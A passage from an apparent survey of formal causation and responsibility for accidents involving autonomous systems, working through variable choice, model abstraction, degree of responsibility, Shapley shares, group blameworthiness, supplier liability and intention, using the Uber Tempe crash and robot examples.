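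The example adapts one from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that Halpern discusses in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014). Halpern used the 2005 definition, under which A's command is a cause by itself in the four-variable model, but the added variables reverse the verdict in the same way. He thinks the original model was incomplete, because it fits two stories about which people have different intuitions. He also allows the added variables to have no physical counterpart, as long as they help the modeller structure the story. That is too permissive for an accident investigation. If RA corresponds to nothing in the truck, supplier A could clear itself by choosing how to describe the controller.

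### Rules for choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock treat the choice of variables as partly subjective, but once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. The choice of variables can therefore be criticised too, because some sets of variables make it impossible to write correct equations.

A variable may have too few values. In one example, a front door sticks, and only a hard push will open it. A yes-or-no variable for a hard push is enough to explain whether the door opens. If any push also sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs three values to explain both the door and the alarm: no push, a normal push and a hard push. A variable for a car's braking may likewise need separate values for gentle and hard braking if the investigator wants to explain both a passenger's bruises and a collision.

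Different variables should not be logically linked. Martha cannot say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so a model with a variable for each would allow an impossible intervention. The values of a single variable must also exclude one another. Suppose the truck's modeller replaces RA and RB with one variable that is 1 if B's command reaches the motor and 0 if A's does. The model then can't represent a broken wire, where neither command gets through. That possibility cleared supplier A, so without it A's command is again part of a joint cause.

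A variable can also presuppose that an event occurred. The truck's speed when it hit the worker has no value if the truck missed him, so a model with this speed as its outcome cannot be used to ask what would have prevented the collision.

These rules exclude bad models, but they can leave more than one good one. Halpern adapts an example from the philosopher Ned Hall into a story about a survey. Alice reports that Betty prefers the Democrats, David reports that Edward does too, and a clerk records both preferences. David's report clearly does not cause the clerk's record of Betty's preference. But if we replace the variable for Alice's report with one for whether the two reports agree, the record of Betty's preference depends on David's report and on the agreement, so David's report becomes a but-for cause of it. Hall called this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that it would be correct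 if nobody had asked Betty and the clerk had relied on a friend who knew only that Betty and Edward agreed. The reply is convincing because the two sets of variables fit different ways of collecting the information, and an investigator could find out which way the clerk used.

### Whether more detail settles the verdict

One remedy is to keep adding detail until the answer stops changing. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a lawyer could object to a model if adding one more variable would reverse its verdict, and that a verdict that stays the same from some point on is a strong reason to accept the model. They expected an added variable to change the verdict only when it creates a new path in the graph. The added detail does create a new path in the truck example, where the selector has one arrow to the collision in the four-variable model and two separate paths to it in the routing model.

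Halpern later studied the question using *conservative extensions*. A conservative extension adds variables to a model without changing how any intervention on the original variables affects the other original variables. The routing and gate models are both conservative extensions of the four-variable model.

A verdict can provably alternate between yes and no forever along a series of conservative extensions. Suppose an alarm sounds and a lift arrives, and neither affects the other. An engineer then discovers a closed relay. The lift would not have come if both the relay had been open and the alarm had been silent. Under the 2005 definition, we may suppose that the relay was open, so the alarm becomes a cause of the lift's arrival. Adding a component that neutralises the relay's effect can mean that the alarm is no longer a cause, and adding another relay can make it a cause again.

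Halpern does not think that this matters much in practice, since most undiscovered variables make a difference only in very unusual circumstances. He shows that the alternation stops if we rank worlds by normality and treat any departure of the new variables from their equations as abnormal. A single event that is not a cause then remains a non-cause whatever we add. An event that is a cause may lose that status, but cannot regain it. (A combination of events can change once from non-cause to cause.)

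He accepts that the assumption is strong. It implies that the new variables behaved normally during the accident, whereas investigators often add a variable precisely because something behaved abnormally. The assumption also fits badly with the 2015 definition. In the robot-arm case, the picking command counted as a cause only because we kept the cleaning command from moving the arm, contrary to that variable's equation. If such departures are too abnormal to consider, the picking command is no longer a cause by itself. The theorem therefore gives limited reassurance about accident models.

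In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tries to solve the problem by proposing a theory of causation whose verdicts don't change when a modeller removes an inessential variable. The theory would prevent some reversals, but people could still disagree about which variables are essential.

### A company as one variable or many

Models also differ in how finely they divide an organisation. Uber's software lacked two design features, Q and H (which no longer stands for a collision), and needed both to brake in time (S = 1). Suppose a separate team was responsible for each feature. As before, neither omission is a but-for cause by itself.

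A second model replaces Q and H with a single variable G for the company, which counts how many of the two features it built. S is 1 only if G is 2. G was 0, and setting it to 2 makes the software brake, so the company's conduct is a but-for cause. Both models are accurate. A court deciding whether the company should pay has good reason to use G, because otherwise a company could escape the but-for test by dividing its work among enough teams. A manager deciding which team to retrain needs the separate variables Q and H.

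Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, work out when such merging is legitimate. They define a function τ that turns each detailed state into a summary, here by adding Q and H. We can then predict the summarised effect of an intervention either by working out its effect in the detailed model and summarising the result, or by summarising the intervention and working out its effect in the simpler model. The simpler model is a *τ-abstraction* of the detailed one only if both methods give the same answer in every context and for every allowed intervention.

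A count does not always pass this test. In the rebuilt Tempe model, Uber could have left Volvo's brake on (B) or had its software brake in time (S). Suppose we replace B and S with the number of these things Uber did. If Volvo's brake was broken, leaving it on would not have prevented the collision, but timely braking by the software would have. The count is 1 in both cases even though the outcomes differ, so the merged model would sometimes predict the wrong outcome.

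Even a legitimate merger of variables makes some questions impossible to ask. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a modeller merges 99 voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only each group's total. The merged model correctly predicts the effect of running an advertisement, but it cannot represent making voter 3 vote yes, because one vote does not determine the group's total. Similarly, a model that contains only G cannot represent the question "What if only the first team had done its job?"

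The guarantee covers the effects of interventions, and Beckers and Halpern leave actual causation across levels to later work. In the case of the Uber teams, a correct merger turns a joint cause into a but-for cause, so actual causation needs separate treatment. The guarantee also covers only how one model relates to another, not how either relates to the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that a τ-abstraction can turn a model that correctly predicts real interventions into one that does not. An investigator who merges variables should therefore keep the detailed model and make it available to the other parties.

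### Who builds the model

Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, argue that building a causal model is a social act. They draw on the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that people pick out one event as the cause of another in order to solve some problem. There is no natural starting point, so a model of the Tempe crash could begin with the operator braking late, the software misclassifying Herzberg, the operator starting the car, or the engineers assembling it. Whoever chooses the starting point also decides whose conduct can be questioned, since anything the modeller makes exogenous cannot be a cause.

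They apply this to the three designs of the Uber car, in which the operator could take over, could act only through the software, or had no influence. They expect that insurers and carmakers would probably prefer one of the first two designs. Many people take the phrase "autonomous driving" to mean that the operator had no influence, and therefore that the company should answer for the crash.

Poechhacker and Kacianka want the people affected to agree on what accountability means before anyone applies a model. Both those people and the model's developers must be able to understand and accept it. They call for field studies of how people in different institutions explain what algorithms do and hold one another to account, so that modellers can build on those explanations. They also want a broad public discussion of competing models, and accept that different communities may still disagree.

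The argument is right about the choice of variables, and a company that investigates its own accident has an obvious interest in that choice. But it goes too far in replacing the question of which model is better with the question of which best reflects how the social groups concerned experience causality. The three designs differ on a matter of fact. Uber's software gave up control when the operator turned the wheel, so the design in which she had no influence is wrong about that car, however intuitive people find it.

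### Locating and testing a disagreement

The best defence of structural causal models is that building one requires people to write down their assumptions, a point Poechhacker and Kacianka make. An investigator who says only that "human error" caused a crash is hard to refute. If the investigator writes a model, an opponent can examine its variables, arrows and equations and point to any that are wrong.

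| Disagreement about | Example from Tempe | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A variable | Should the model include a second operator? | Adding the variable and checking whether the verdict changes |
| An arrow | Did the operator's commands pass through Uber's software? | Design documents or a test drive |
| An equation | Would Volvo's brake have been enough without Uber's software? | A track test |
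| The context | Was Volvo's brake working that night? | Logs and an inspection of the car |

Changing one symbol in a model can change which parties' decisions count as causes. In the rebuilt Tempe model, T = S ∨ E ∨ D, so any one response is enough. Poechhacker and Kacianka mention an alternative in which the brake and the software must both act, which would give T = (S ∧ E) ∨ D. Leaving Volvo's brake on would then not have prevented the collision by itself, and the operator's failure to brake would be the only but-for cause among the parties' decisions. Experiments can address this disagreement. Thatcham Research's test of a standard XC90, which braked without any second system, is evidence against the alternative equation, although the test car did not have Uber's equipment.

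Missing arrows also have testable consequences. The delivery robot's model has no arrow between the sensor failing and the supervisor pressing the stop button. If the exogenous variables behind them are independent, supervisors should press the button equally often whether or not the sensor has failed. If company records showed that they press it in 1 per cent of minutes with a working sensor and 40 per cent of minutes with a failed one, the model would need an arrow or a common cause. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it because, as Poechhacker and Kacianka note, some other model will probably fit the same data.

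Data cannot reveal a variable that nobody thought to record, so the parties need a chance to review the model. Kacianka and Pretschner recommend open discussion and, ideally, peer review. In a dispute, each side should be able to add variables for the other's conduct and rerun the calculation.

If several models remain defensible, the investigator can report which verdicts hold in all of them. In the truck example, supplier B's command is a cause in every model, so the investigator can establish that without opening the controller. Only the verdict on supplier A depends on the wiring. Halpern suggests giving each model a probability. If an engineer thinks the routing model is 80 per cent likely and the gate model 20 per cent likely, the probability that A's command was part of a cause is 20 per cent.

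Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, studies when it is worth averaging over rival models in this way. The paper considers decisions based on the size of an effect when it is unclear which of two variables influences the other. Averaging helps when the uncertainty is at least moderate, the models imply substantially different effects, and the loss from a mistake depends strongly on the size of the effect. Similarly, averaging over models of an accident should be worth the extra work if the models differ on the responsibility of a party that may have to pay.

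Assigning probabilities to the models makes sense when they differ on a fact, such as how a controller works. It does not help with the four experts on the traffic accident, because their models can all be true at once. An investigator who wants to consider the road, the training, the pub and the break-up together should put all four into one model.

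## How is responsibility divided among several causes?

In the rebuilt Tempe model, the collision has three but-for causes: Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's brake, the software's failure to brake and the operator's failure to brake. A court dividing compensation needs more than this list, and so does an engineer who can fix only one thing. Researchers have proposed several ways to assign numbers to causes. Some measure how close a cause came to being decisive, and others divide a fixed total among the causes. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both usually lie between 0 and 1.

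### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern start from an election that Mr B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but each becomes decisive if five others switch sides, since the vote is then 6–5. The degree of responsibility of an event is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Here k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If Mr B had won 6–5, k would be 0 and each of his six voters would have a degree of 1. An event that is not a cause, such as a vote for the loser, has a degree of 0.

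The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and to 6 in the second. They need not sum to 1, because we calculate each one separately, by asking how much else would have to change before that event decided the outcome. Every but-for cause has a degree of 1, including all three failures in the rebuilt Tempe model. Anyone who called the operator "100 per cent responsible" on this basis would have to say the same of both of Uber's failures.

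Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition". It counts changes and ignores their size. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, both may split their votes, and all 11 go to Mr B. The smaller voter becomes decisive after one change, if the larger voter splits 4–4, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the larger voter controlled 1,000 votes and the smaller only one. Halpern considers giving each variable a weight, which the modeller would have to choose, or making the degree shrink faster, as 1/2ᵏ for k changes. He also suggests counting how many of the possible changes make the smaller voter decisive. The larger voter could have voted in eight other ways, and three of them (giving Mr B 3, 4 or 5 votes) do so, for a degree of 3/8. Accident models have the same weakness, since pressing a pedal and redesigning a car's software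 can each count as one change.

### Two counts that disagree about preemption

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out that Chockler and Halpern wrote their formula for the older definition of actual cause, under which every cause is a single event. Halpern's 2015 definition allows joint causes and needs a different count. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2017), Alechina, Halpern and Logan use 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number that the investigator holds at their actual values. If there are several ways to show that an event is part of a cause, they use the smallest k. *AUDITA* uses the same formula to grade commands between robots and other AI agents.

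The degrees of responsibility in the elections stay the same. In the 11–0 vote, any six voters form a joint cause and nothing is held fixed, so each voter's degree is again 1/6. When two start commands reach the robot arm together and either would have moved it, each command's degree is also unchanged, at 1/2.

The two formulas give different degrees of responsibility when the picking command arrives first and preempts the cleaning command. To show that the picking command is a cause, we hold A2 at its actual value of 0, which means the cleaning command does not move the arm. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, this does not count as a change because A2 keeps the value it had, so the picking command's degree is 1. Under the later formula, we count one variable in the cause and one held fixed, so the degree is 1/2.

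Chockler and Halpern give both numbers for an equivalent story, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in their introduction but 1 in their worked example, where it drops back to 1/2 if the modeller excludes the case where Billy throws and misses. Chockler's 2016 survey counts the variables in the set W whether or not their values change, which also gives 1/2.

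The gap can be much wider. If nine other programs had sent commands that would have moved the arm, the picking command's degree would still be 1 by the first formula. The later formula would give 1/10, because we would have to hold nine variables fixed, or 1/2 if the modeller used a single variable for "some other program moves the arm". A degree is therefore hard to interpret unless the investigator also reports the formula and the model.

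### Dividing a fixed total

Shares of a compensation payment have to add up to the whole payment. The usual tool for this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains that people make by cooperating. To apply it to an accident, we imagine correcting the failures one at a time, record how much difference each correction makes, and average that difference for each failure over every possible order.

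The three failures in the rebuilt Tempe model can be corrected in six orders. Whichever correction comes first prevents the collision, and the other two add nothing. Each correction comes first in two of the six orders, so each failure's share of responsibility is 1/3.

Now suppose that Volvo's brake and the operator could each have slowed the car but not stopped it from hitting Herzberg, so that avoiding her would have required either both of them or the software alone. The equation becomes T = S ∨ (E ∧ D). Correcting the software makes the difference in every order except the two where it comes last, so its share is 4/6. Switching Volvo's brake back on makes the difference only when it comes after the operator's correction and before the software's, so its share is 1/6. The operator's share is also 1/6, by the same reasoning.

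| Case | Degree (later formula) | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, any one correction enough | 1 for each of the three | 1/3 each |
| Tempe, software alone or the other two together | Software 1; the others 1/2 each | Software 2/3; the others 1/6 each |
| Robot arm, both commands arrive together | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Robot arm, picking command arrives first | Picking 1/2; cleaning 0 | 1/2 each |

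The last row shows a defect in this use of the Shapley value. Withdrawing either command alone leaves the worker injured, and withdrawing both prevents the injury, so the two programs get equal shares even though the cleaning command never moved the arm. The calculation uses what would have happened after each correction, but not how the injury actually happened. An investigator can avoid this by first removing every event that is not an actual cause. *AUDITA* has a similar step. Before evaluating counterfactuals, it discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.

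Shares also depend on whether we divide responsibility among failures or among legal persons. Two of the three Tempe failures were Uber's, so if compensation were $900,000 and each failure carried a third of it, Uber would pay $600,000 and the operator $300,000. If we instead divided the compensation among legal persons, the only agents that Kacianka and Pretschner consider, we would treat Uber as correcting both of its failures at once, and Uber and the operator would owe $450,000 each. Volvo would owe nothing under either method. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one division, so the parties or the court must choose. *AUDITA* avoids this problem for degrees of responsibility by giving each agent the highest degree of any of its actions, so Uber's degree is 1 however many failures the model lists.

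### When better performance brings more blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams of agents that perform worse than they could, and divide the shortfall among the agents. With Shapley shares, an agent's blame can rise when it improves the team's result.

For example, a warehouse truck might have a driving program and a monitor that can limit its speed. With a good driving program, the truck would make 10 deliveries an hour at full speed and 4 at reduced speed. The actual program is faulty, so the truck makes none at full speed and 2 at reduced speed.

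Suppose the monitor allows full speed, so the truck makes no deliveries. If we correct the monitor first, it slows the truck and adds 2 deliveries. If we correct the driving program first, the truck makes all 10, and correcting the monitor adds nothing. The monitor's blame is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. Now suppose the monitor slows the truck, which is the best it can do with the faulty driving program. Correcting the monitor first adds nothing. If we correct the driving program first, the truck makes 4 deliveries, and correcting the monitor to allow full speed adds another 6. The monitor's blame triples to 3 because slowing the truck would have been the wrong choice with a better driving program.

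Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid where one agent steers and a second can override it for a penalty. The second agent plans using a model of the first. It did as well as it could when that model was accurate, but its Shapley blame was lower with some inaccurate models.

They prove that no method can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- The agents' blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
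- Interchangeable agents get equal blame.
- An agent that makes no difference to any group gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for a policy that does at least as well, if the others keep theirs.

The Shapley value meets the first three conditions. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation, a method that drops the first condition and meets a weaker form of the fourth. For each group of agents, it divides the improvement the group could make equally among the members who can make a difference to some group. It then averages over the groups. In the truck example, slowing down lowers the monitor's blame from about 2.3 to 1.3, but the monitor and the driving program are then blamed for only 3.3 of the shortfall of 8 between them. The method therefore suits a developer who wants to reward good behaviour, but does not suit a court that must ensure the full damages are paid.

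Investigators face a similar choice when evidence is incomplete. If they use a best guess of how each agent behaves, they typically give somebody too much blame. They can prevent this by giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, but the weaker the evidence, the more of the shortfall they leave unassigned.

### Blame that belongs to a group

Sometimes no member of a group could have changed the outcome alone, though the group could easily have done so together. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each fisherman's individual blameworthiness is close to 0, because he correctly believed that his own restraint would make no difference. The same problem would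 arise if 100 delivery robots from different companies together blocked a pavement.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score the group first. They compare what it did with what it could have arranged:

- group blameworthiness = δ × (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much less likely the outcome would have been under the alternative, c is the extra cost of arranging it, and N sets how much cost matters. If a system of fines would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 95 to 25 per cent, δ is 0.7. With an extra cost of 30 and N set at 100, this alternative gives a blameworthiness of 0.7 × (100 − 30)/100 = 0.49. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value that any feasible alternative gives. If the fishermen share no language and cannot coordinate at any reasonable cost, the group's blameworthiness is close to 0.

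The Shapley value then divides the group's score among its members. It is the only method of division that assigns the whole score, does not depend on the members' names, and never reduces a member's share when that member's contribution to every group's score stays the same or increases.

Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a committee of seven that rejects a good bill, which needed four votes. One member who voted no believed that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, and that members could raise everyone's chances by lobbying together. Given her beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.39 and hers is 0.073. If the cost assigned to changing her vote were a quarter as large, her score would be 0.12 and the group's would stay the same. If lobbying were less effective, the group's score would fall to 0.317 but hers would rise slightly, to 0.079. They explain that her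 own vote can matter more when the group has fewer good alternatives.

The method works well for a committee of seven but less well for the hundred fishermen. The group no longer escapes blame, but if the fishermen are all alike, each gets only a hundredth of the group's score, which is 0.0049 in the example above and could never exceed 0.01. The philosopher David Cooper would reject the division itself. He compares some collective wrongs to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not in measurable amounts from each one.

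Joint and several liability also keeps blame from being diluted among several parties. An injured person can recover the full damages from any one liable party, who must then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern expect degrees of blameworthiness to matter mainly at this second stage, after the victim has been paid.

### Charging the suppliers of faulty parts

A carmaker that has compensated a victim may want to recover money from the suppliers of the faulty parts. *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) proposes a formula that manufacturers and suppliers could write into their contracts. The formula requires a specification of what output each component should produce from given inputs, and a precise definition of failure.

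A set of components is a cause if replacing all of them with parts that meet their specifications would have ended the failure, but replacing only some would not. To find the liability of component X, we take each cause that includes X and replace all the other components in it. The system still fails, and we measure its distance from the edge of the failure region. This distance is X's effect, because replacing X as well would end the failure. We average X's effect over all the causes that include X, then scale the results so that the components' liabilities add up to 1. Aryan and colleagues call this *k-leg liability*, where k is the maximum size of cause considered.

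In one example, an emergency braking system fails if it produces a force of 250 or more. The speedometer and the radar each give 20 when they should give 10, and a braking coefficient is 18 when it should be 10. A final component multiplies each pair of these numbers, takes the largest product, and adds a constant that is 10 too high, which gives a force of 420. Replacing any single part does not prevent the failure, but replacing any two of the speedometer, the radar and the braking coefficient does.

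To find the speedometer's liability, we first replace only the radar, which lowers the force to 380, or 130 above the limit. Replacing only the coefficient leaves the force at 420, or 170 above the limit. The average excess is 150. The radar's average is also 150, and the coefficient's is 130. Dividing each by the total of 430 gives liabilities of about 35, 35 and 30 per cent. The final component is faulty too, but it has no liability because replacing it is never needed to end the failure. The Shapley value, applied to the reductions in excess force, would assign its supplier about 3 per cent.

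Aryan and colleagues prove that a component has a liability of 0 if it meets its specification or is not part of any cause. They also prove that raising k beyond the size of the largest cause does not change the liabilities. If a car crashes only when its braking and lane-changing systems both fail, and the two systems share no components, then no cause contains components from both, so an investigator can examine each system separately. For a fixed k, the time needed to compute liability grows polynomially with the number of components, while the time needed to compute Shapley values grows exponentially.

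The two methods usually agree. Aryan and colleagues compared them on random linear systems of 5 to 14 components. For each system, they added up the differences between the shares that the two methods gave each component, a total that can be at most 2. With k set at 3, the total exceeded 0.4 in at most 7.3 per cent of cases for any size of system. However, random linear systems are very different from a car's software.

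Oddly, when several components are each a but-for cause, the formula assigns them equal responsibility, even if one was slightly out of specification and another far out of it. It measures the same distance for each of them because no other component has to be replaced first.

A more serious limit is that the formula cannot attribute harm to a flawed specification. If a supplier had built the one-second pause before emergency braking to Uber's specification, the formula would rightly assign the supplier no responsibility for it, but it would not hold Uber responsible for the bad design either. Aryan and colleagues leave design flaws to future work, so for now the scheme can divide responsibility between a manufacturer and its suppliers only when the manufacturer's specification was sound.

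### Who was decisive, who pays and what to repair

The degree of responsibility suits an investigator who wants to know how close an event came to deciding the outcome. The Shapley value is suitable for dividing a bill once the parties have agreed who will share it and have excluded events that were not causes. Suppliers with agreed specifications can use k-leg liability. None of these numbers can justify making someone pay in the first place.

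An engineer deciding what to repair should start from the causes themselves. If either of two commands would have moved the robot arm, each has a Shapley share of 1/2, and both programs must be corrected. The shares are also 1/2 each if the arm needed both commands, but then correcting one program is enough. The degrees of responsibility do distinguish the cases, since they are 1/2 each in the first and 1 each in the second. When one repair is enough, the best choice may be the cheapest or most reliable one, even if another party owes more.

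Chockler and Halpern also suggest calculating degrees of responsibility for a system that is working correctly, before anything goes wrong. A component with a degree of 1 for the system's success is a single point of failure. If three components can each do a job alone, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system still works if any two fail. Alechina and colleagues suggest using the degrees after a failure to decide which agents to investigate first and which to leave out when reassigning tasks.

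Calculating the exact degree of responsibility can take too long in a large system. Alechina and colleagues show that the calculation is quick for team plans in which every task depends on one fixed set of earlier tasks, but NP-complete when there are alternative ways to prepare for a task. Chockler reports that, to avoid this, engineers who check hardware designs set a threshold and look only for causes with a degree above it.

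## What do knowledge, intention and duty add to causation?

Several formal accounts of responsibility add conditions on what an agent believed, what it was trying to achieve and what it had a duty to find out. They do so because an investigator calculates a degree of responsibility knowing what happened, while the people and machines in the accident had to act without that knowledge. For example, a supervisor may have trusted a sensor that had never failed, or a driving program may have classified a wet road as dry.

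### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern represent an agent's uncertainty by an epistemic state, which lists the models and contexts the agent thought possible before acting and gives each a probability. A doctor may be unsure whether a patient has high blood pressure, which is uncertainty about the context, or unsure what a drug does, which is uncertainty about the equations. The *degree of blame* is the action's expected degree of responsibility. For each possibility, we work out the degree of responsibility that the action would have for the outcome, multiply it by the probability, and add up the results:

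- degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × degree of responsibility in (M, u)

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle is loaded, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which one is loaded. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each thought there was one chance in ten that his rifle was loaded, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the loaded rifle had been certain that it held a blank, his degree of responsibility would still be 1 and his degree of blame would be 0.

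The calculation also covers uncertainty about other agents. Suppose the picking program in the robot-arm example assigns equal probability to four situations when it sends its command: the arm has already hit the worker, or a cleaning command will arrive at the same moment, later, or not at all. The picking command's degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so its degree of blame is 5/8. The later formula gives a preempting command a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which lowers the degree of blame to 1/2.

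According to Chockler and Halpern, legal theorists have used three epistemic states to assess blame: what the agent believed before acting, what the agent should have believed then, and what the agent believes afterwards. The last usually gives a higher degree of blame. For example, a doctor whose patient has just died will think it more likely than before that the treatment was dangerous.

### What the alternative would have cost

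The degree of blame does not account for the cost to the agent of acting differently. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* includes this cost. Its formula for individuals is δ × (N − c) / N, which Friedenberg and Halpern later extended to groups. Here δ is how much more likely the outcome was under the agent's action than under an alternative, and c is the extra cost of that alternative. Negative values of either count as 0. As before, a larger N gives cost less weight.

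Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car while a cyclist is riding beside it. The driving program can brake in its lane or swerve. It assigns a utility of −100 to hitting either person and −5 to the damage swerving does to the car.

| Action | Chance of hitting the pedestrian | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Damage | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 60% | 0% | 0 | −60 |
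| Swerve | 0% | 20% | −5 | −25 |

If the car brakes and hits the pedestrian, δ is 0.6. With N set at 100 and damage as the only cost, the blameworthiness is 0.6 × 95/100 = 0.57. If we also count the danger to the cyclist, the extra cost of swerving rises to 25 and the blameworthiness falls to 0.45. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the modeller partly decides what counts as a cost, so a manufacturer defending the car would argue for including more costs of swerving.

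If the car swerves and hits the cyclist, its blameworthiness for the cyclist's injury is 0.2, even though swerving is the better choice. The formula does not discount this score, because braking has a lower cost than swerving. The formula assesses one outcome at a time, so an agent can have a positive score without having chosen badly.

### What the agent should have known

The probabilities in the formula need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a driver who has had several beers and believes an accident is unlikely. Judging the driver by that belief would be absurd.

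Suppose the driving program assumed a dry road and estimated a 20 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian if it braked. Braking then scored slightly better than swerving, at −20 against −25, and its blameworthiness was 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. But the car's rain sensor had detected a wet road, where the chance was 60 per cent. If the program should have used that reading, its blameworthiness is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Duty therefore affects the result through the choice of probabilities, but the formula does not specify what an agent had a duty to know.

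Dastani and Yazdanpanah consider a self-driving car that turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian who was hidden by a building. Not knowing she was there may excuse the car, unless it could have learned what was round the corner from another vehicle or a camera on the building. They raise similar doubts about excuses based on rules and preferences. A traffic law against leaving the road might excuse a car that stays on it and hits someone, but perhaps not if the only penalty for leaving the road is a fine. A car is not necessarily excused because its manufacturer programmed it to protect its passengers first, either. They leave these questions to the courts.

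Which standard applies depends on the kind of liability. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes intention-based liability models, which require actual knowledge of the relevant facts, from negligence-based ones, which require an agent to understand and avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. The program that ignored its rain sensor would be much less likely to be found liable under the first than under the second.

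### What the agent was trying to do

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by asking whether an agent would have acted the same way if its action had made no difference to a given outcome. To apply the test, we fix the outcome at the value the action would give it and check whether some alternative action then becomes at least as good as the one taken.

To test whether the car's program swerved in order to affect the pedestrian, we hold the pedestrian's outcome fixed as it would be after swerving, which is unhurt, and let the car brake instead. Nobody is hit and the expected utility is 0, which is better than the −25 for swerving. The program therefore did swerve in order to affect what happened to the pedestrian. For the cyclist, we hold only his situation fixed, with its 20 per cent risk of a collision, and again let the car brake. The expected utility is −60 − 20 = −80, which is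 worse than swerving, so the program did not intend to affect the cyclist, and hitting him was a side effect.

Sometimes we have to fix several outcomes together. Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella because he would profit from each death, and either one alone would be reason enough. If we fix only one death, he still plants the bomb, which would suggest that he intended neither. The definition therefore uses a minimal set of outcomes that, when fixed together, remove his reason to act. Here that set is both deaths. An agent also has to intend a particular result, the best one it thought possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous cancer operation intends the cure, even if the patient dies.

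Whether a harm counts as intended can depend on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the impact.

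For machines, the more practical difficulty is finding the utilities. An investigator can read them from an explicit utility function, but most neural networks do not have one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) infers intention from behaviour instead, but treats behaviour only as evidence, because an agent acting at random might do the same thing by chance. It also argues that makers of agents that cause harm intentionally should meet a higher standard than makers of agents that cause it negligently or by accident. This seems right if the intention came from objectives the maker chose.

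*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, each of which includes the one before. An agent is *causally* responsible for an outcome if it brought it about, *informationally* responsible if it did so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if it also did so intentionally. A car that swerved only to save the pedestrian, knowing for certain that it would hit the cyclist, would be informationally but not motivationally responsible for the cyclist's injury.

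### Minimising the outcome, then the chance of causing it

An agent can intend a death and still have a blameworthiness of 0. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, and is certain that a man called Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones believes that Smith will die whatever he does, so δ is 0, and so is his blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this result reasonable because nobody could be so certain. Beckers disagrees, and gives the example of a highly trained firing squad in which every marksman has a loaded rifle and is sure that the others will hit the prisoner. None of them thinks that his own shot changes the chance of death, so under this definition nobody would be responsible for it.

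In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers requires three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome:

- Control: the agent had control over its action.
- Causal: the action caused the outcome, under the counterfactual NESS definition.
- Epistemic: the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

The epistemic condition is circular because it uses the word "responsibility". Beckers replaces it with a rule that the agent should first minimise the probability of the outcome and then, if several actions do so equally well, choose the one least likely to *cause* the outcome. An agent that knowingly fails to do this meets the epistemic condition. Each marksman meets it, because holding his fire would have left the prisoner's chance of death unchanged and removed any chance that he caused it.

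The order of the two steps matters. Braham and van Hees had asked agents only to minimise the probability of causing the outcome, and Beckers shows how this can go wrong with the example of a bomb that has two switches and three detonators. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin who controls switch 2 believes there is a 60 per cent chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. Turning on switch 2 raises the chance of an explosion from 60 to 100 per cent, but it lowers the chance that his own choice causes the explosion from 60 to 40 per cent, because leaving switch 2 off would help to activate the first detonator if switch 1 were on. If he turns it on, he has done the right thing under Braham and van Hees's rule but is responsible for the explosion under Beckers's.

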